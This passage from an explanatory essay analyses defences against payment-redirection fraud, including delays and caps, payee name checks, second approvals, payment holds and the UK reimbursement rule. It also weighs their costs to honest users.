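In the worst case the delay achieves nothing, but the cap still limits the loss to an amount the company chose in advance. A thief who has read the thread can also pick out the partners who never speak, so the lower rows are probably more realistic than the first. Calling the supplier before releasing the money would be better than relying on a chance conversation.

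The cap has to cover the account, not just each payment. Otherwise, the thief could ask for the money in 25 instalments. If the company scheduled them all for the same day, the expected loss would return to about $84,900. At one instalment a day, it would be about $11,400, because the fraud would have to go undetected for another day each time.

The thief could still make a profit. In the earlier invented example, intercepting one relationship cost an agent $152. At that price, and with the 30% chance of contact, the thief would break even if the company accepted the false details in about 0.06% of attempts with no limits, 0.18% with the delay, and 4.4% with both limits.

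### Matching the name to the account

The best-documented measure in use is a check that the payee's name matches the account number. The UK introduced its version, Confirmation of Payee, in 2020, and a similar EU rule took effect on 9 October 2025. Banco de España's *New Verification of Payee service launches for free on 9 October 2025* (2025) explains that the payer's bank asks the payee's bank whether the name matches, and the payee's bank replies that it matches, closely matches, doesn't match, or can't be checked. If the match is close, the payer also sees the real name on the account. The payer's bank must make this check before the payer can authorise the transfer, according to the Euro Banking Association's guide *Key Challenges for VOP Matching Checks* (2025).

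Checking a payee's name against the account number directly targets the packaging fraud. Latvijas Banka's *Results from the first months of the Instant Verification Service* describes fraudsters who give the name of a payee the victim knows but substitute their own account number. The central bank handled 57.4 million checks in the first five months. In a survey, 68% of the population had noticed the checks, and half of those said such checks had helped prevent an incorrect transfer, though incorrect transfers can be typing mistakes as well as fraud.

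The same uncertainty affects the UK's best-known figure. Finextra's *Confirmation of Payee five years on*, by a member of the team that built the UK service, reports that claims for payments to the wrong account have fallen by 59% as a share of transfers. That figure mostly measures mistakes, which the check was originally meant to address, according to *Shaping payments in Australia*, from the service's operator. The Finextra article also reports that losses from some types of fraud fell by 20–40%.

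The figures for invoice and mandate scams in the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from UK Finance, the banking trade association, are more relevant. In these scams the victim means to pay a genuine payee, but a criminal redirects the payment, often after intercepting emails or getting into an email account. The averages and percentages in the table are calculated from UK Finance's totals.

| Invoice and mandate scams in the UK | 2020 | 2025 |
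|---|---|---|
| Cases | 4,721 | 2,305 |
| Total lost | £68.8 million | £41.3 million |
| Average loss per case | £14,600 | £17,900 |
| Payments per case | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Share of losses returned to victims | 43% | 48% |

Cases fell by half while the name check spread, as we would expect if the check worked. But banks also tightened other controls in those years, and there is no comparable group of payers without the check. Language models became cheap and capable over the same period, so AI has not yet caused a visible rise in this kind of reported fraud in the UK, although cases might have fallen faster without AI.

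Evidence from the EU is thinner. After a year of checks on 404 million transfers, Portugal's central bank said that its name-checking services had significantly reduced fraud and errors, but *Serviço de verificação de beneficiário permitiu 404 milhões de transferências mais seguras* (Alves, 2026) gives no figure for the reduction. Eftsure's *A name check at payment is the floor, not the finish line* cites statistics from EBA Clearing, a payments company, as showing no significant reduction across the system. Eftsure sells payment protection to businesses, so it has a reason to stress the limits of a free check.

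The simplest way for a thief to get around the check is to explain the mismatch in advance, for example by saying that the new account belongs to the supplier's parent company. The payer still decides whether to proceed, as Deutsche Bank's *Verification of Payee* points out, and may be used to ignoring warnings. Natixis CIB's *Verification of Payee* reports that in the first month, 80% of 180 million French transactions produced a full or partial match. About 36 million did not, and presumably nearly all of those were honest.

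A thief can also open an account in the right name. The account that received Norfund's $10 million had the same name as the real borrower, so a name check might have approved it. The payment also went from Norway to Mexico, and PYMNTS's *Europe’s Payee Checks Set the Pace as US Plans Take Shape* (2026) notes that checks on recipients still depend on systems each country builds itself.

### Second approvals and held payments

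Many companies require two people to approve a change of bank details. This stops a dishonest clerk and catches some careless mistakes. It does much less against an intruder in the email thread if both people read the same emails, since whatever convinces the bookkeeper will probably convince her manager. The second person helps most by checking the change against a different source, such as the original contract or a call to the number on file.

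An intruder can also supply the second approval. Norfund's attackers reportedly set up an account in the name of an employee who could authorise payments. There seem to be no figures on how many frauds two-person approval stops, so the case for it depends on reasoning about how attacks work.

Banks can also hold risky payments. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) describes UK banks and payment firms that introduced such holds along with better monitoring and clearer warnings. One firm said its losses were about 50% lower than forecast. This figure doesn't show how much the holds achieved, because the firm made all these changes together and compared its losses with its own forecast.

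The evidence is better for acting before the money leaves. Sending firms recovered only 16% of the value of the claims that qualified for reimbursement. Fraudsters can avoid some payment holds by asking for smaller amounts, and Frontier Economics found some evidence that they do.

### Who bears the loss

Since October 2024, UK payment firms have had to repay eligible victims who were deceived into authorising a transfer. The sending and receiving firms split the repayment equally, up to £85,000 per claim. Before then, the receiving firm had little financial reason to care whether a new customer was a thief.

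Frontier Economics evaluated the rule for the Payment Systems Regulator, which had introduced it. In the first year, the value of this fraud on the UK's main instant payment system was about 21% lower than in 2023, a reduction of £73 million a year. The share of losses that firms repaid rose from 54% to 65%. Firms' other costs, such as prevention and claims handling, rose by an estimated £44 million to £56 million a year.

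The Payment Systems Regulator's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* attributes the whole fall to the reimbursement rule. The rule applied to every firm at once, which left no comparison group, so Frontier Economics concludes only that it was at least partly responsible. Its main evidence is that the firms with the most to lose improved most. The five firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut them by 52–94%, while none of the five with the lowest rates cut them by more than 23%. Some of that difference may be regression to the mean, since firms tend to improve after an unusually bad period anyway.

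Some fraud probably moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. Frontier Economics estimates that individuals' losses on international transfers rose by £39 million between 2023 and 2025. That is more than half of the £73 million, although the two figures count frauds by different dates.

The rule covers individuals, charities and very small firms paying UK accounts. A larger company in the packaging customer's position would have no right to repayment under it. This is a serious gap for intercepted invoices, because 68% of the losses in UK Finance's invoice category came from business accounts. Businesses got back 38% of what they lost in 2025, while individuals got back 71%. In rough contrast to the UK's treatment of individuals, payment users in Ireland bore €84 million of €112.7 million in fraud losses in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Irish Central Bank Calls for Payment Safeguards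 as Fraud Losses Rise* (2026).

A reimbursement rule divides the loss between the payer and the banks, but it doesn't settle the dispute between the supplier and the customer. The supplier has delivered the boxes and wants its $40,000. The customer has already paid $40,000 and may feel that the supplier should bear the loss if the thief used the supplier's mailbox.

One could apply the reasoning behind the UK's equal split and divide the loss according to what each side could easily have prevented. The supplier could have protected its mailbox, and the customer could have confirmed the new bank details. But the two companies may not know whose mailbox the intruder used, and each would have a reason to hide its own mistakes. They could avoid much of this by agreeing in their contract that new bank details take effect only after a call to a named person, and that a payment made without that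 call doesn't settle the debt.

### Losses that are not payments

None of these controls protects a secret. Zafar and colleagues suggest capping how much information anyone can disclose in one session, which might stop an intruder from copying a whole customer database. But one sentence about a planned takeover can be worth more than the database, and a disclosure can't be held in escrow and reversed like a payment. The Russian intelligence services got into thousands of messaging accounts without needing anyone to make a payment.

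Altered advice can be as harmful as an altered account number. Suppose an accountant writes, "Don't sign before I've seen the final version", and an agent changes this to "You can sign now that I've seen the final version". The client then signs a bad contract with a real company. A cap on payments to changed accounts would have no effect, because every payment under the contract goes to the right account. A cooling-off period on the contract might help if the client and accountant spoke during it.

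An intruder can also damage the relationship itself, either deliberately, by making one side sound rude or evasive, or as a side effect of theft. Repaying the money may not repair that damage. Frontier Economics cites a survey in which 85% of victims of authorised payment fraud reported long-term effects. In the survey behind the Payment Systems Regulator's *One year on impact of APP reimbursement on victims*, 42% of victims said they trusted their bank more afterwards, while 38% trusted social media platforms less. These figures don't cover trust in the person the fraudster imitated, which may be harder to restore.

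### The cost to honest users

Zafar and colleagues accept that delays and caps affect everyone. They argue that slowing down only the frauds would require detecting them, and they have given up on reliable detection. But a company can apply delays and caps only to a risky kind of action without knowing which instances are fraudulent, and these restrictions are much easier to justify.

Suppose again that one in 200 requests to change bank details is false. For each false request, 199 honest suppliers wait three days. If the only cost is interest at 5% a year, their combined cost is about 8% of one payment. With a 30% daily chance of contact, the delay saves about 66% of one payment on average. It would still break even if only one request in 1,600 were false. Delaying every payment, including those to accounts the company has used for years, would be much harder to justify. Delays could also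 leave some suppliers without the money to pay wages on time, which this calculation doesn't include.

The measures already in use have caused limited disruption. Natixis CIB found that name checks had little effect on the number of European transfers in the first weeks, and Frontier Economics found that use of the UK's instant payments kept growing. However, according to FinTech Global, businesses object that one mismatched name can hold up a large batch of payments.

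The benefits are harder to establish because they are losses that didn't happen. UK Finance reported that authorised payment fraud rose by 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million. Less than three weeks later, Frontier Economics reported its 21% fall. The two figures are compatible, mainly because UK Finance counts a fraud when a firm closes the claim, whereas Frontier Economics counts it when it happens and uses 2023 as its baseline. UK Finance also includes larger businesses and international payments. To keep its comparison consistent, Frontier Economics left out losses that victims took more than six months to report, which would exclude a long interception that victims were slow to discover. Neither count includes intruders who only read what they intercept.

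Limits also give power to whoever sets them. Zafar and colleagues note that a platform choosing the size of a cap or the length of a delay would in effect be writing law for its users. Firms can keep considerable discretion even when a regulator writes the law. Under the UK rule, firms repaid between 21% and 94% of losses, though differences in record-keeping explain some of that range. One firm rejected more than a quarter of claims, saying the customer had not been careful enough, while others never used that exception.

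The regulator has promised to consult on more consistent treatment. UK bank customers can already take a complaint to an independent ombudsman, but a landlord may have nobody to appeal to when a rental platform slows down their listing. Regulators could set the caps and delays themselves, though Zafar and colleagues say that this would draw them into designing systems instead of reviewing them, and that the institutions for it don't yet exist.
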